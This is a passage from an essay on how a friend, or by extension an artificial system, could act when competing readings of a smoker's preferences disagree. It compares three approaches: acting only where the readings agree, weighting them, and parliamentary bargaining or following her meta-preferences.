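Another objection is that people's wishes about how others see them can be self-serving. A man who gambled away his savings while taking a dopamine agonist may want his family to blame the drug for all of it, even if he gambled before taking it. A miser would like people to call him prudent. Steiner could reply that we also have meta-preferences against being flattered, and many people do. But someone without them would still get the description he wants. This suggests that a person's wishes about how to be modelled should count as strong evidence of which description is right, but shouldn't settle the question alone.

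### Three ways to act when the descriptions disagree

The smoker's friend still has to decide what to do about the packet. Suppose he finds two readings of her values acceptable. The first relies on what she endorses, so she values quitting and her evening cigarette is a lapse. The second relies on what she chooses, so she values the cigarette and talks about quitting mostly to feel better about smoking.

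He could act only where both readings agree. She doesn't want lung cancer on either reading, so he can drive her to a scan. He can also remind her to ring her sister, but he can't hide the cigarettes or fetch them. This cautious policy suits Steiner's view of cases where models of our preferences diverge. Steiner expects to find situations there in which it no longer makes sense to say that people have preferences, rather than some indescribable paradise.

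The policy has two weaknesses. First, it rules out any action that is wrong on even one reading he accepts, so accepting a single eccentric reading could stop him from doing anything. Second, sometimes there is no neutral option. If the packet is on the table after dinner and he leaves it there, she will probably smoke. A commenter on *Goodhart* raises a similar worry about machines, that every option may be unfamiliar because the future will differ from the past.

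Alternatively, he could weigh the readings. Say that he gives the first a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. On the first reading, hiding the packet is 5 points better for her than leaving it, and on the second it is 6 points worse:

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6

He should therefore hide it. But nothing fixes the size of a point on one reading compared with the other. We can double all the numbers on the second reading without changing how she ranks anything, and the sum becomes:

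0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 12 = −1.8

Now he should leave it. Even the weights are puzzling. They would make sense as probabilities if one reading were true and he didn't know which, but Steiner argues that we needn't combine acceptable models as though only one could be right.

Bargaining can weigh readings without a common scale. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to choosing values for artificial systems, in which imaginary delegates represent the different views and try to reach a settlement. Delegates for the two readings of the smoker might agree that her friend should lock the packet in his car. She could still have a cigarette if she was willing to put on her shoes and ask for the key. This is a better answer than either sum gave. Somebody still has to choose the parliament's rules, though, and Carlsmith points out that we can't settle that by voting under the best rules.

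Finally, he could follow the smoker's meta-preferences, her wishes about how he should interpret her other wishes. On Sunday morning, she asks him to take the packet home and not to give it back, even if she begs. At nine that evening, she begs for it. He has a reason to stick to the earlier request, because she made it knowing what she would say later. But suppose she tells him that she had panicked that morning after reading about a celebrity's illness, and that she wants him to treat her as an adult. That is also a meta-preference, and he can't follow both. He should consider which request she has stood by over the years. If she has thanked him every Monday for refusing, he should probably refuse again.

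He doesn't have to use the same policy for everything. If he keeps a packet from her for one evening and turns out to be wrong, he can apologise and buy her another. If doctors instead offered her an implant that would end her cravings for good but might change her other tastes, as Mr B.'s did, he would have good reason to wait until every acceptable reading favoured it. If he asked her, she would probably want him to be that careful.
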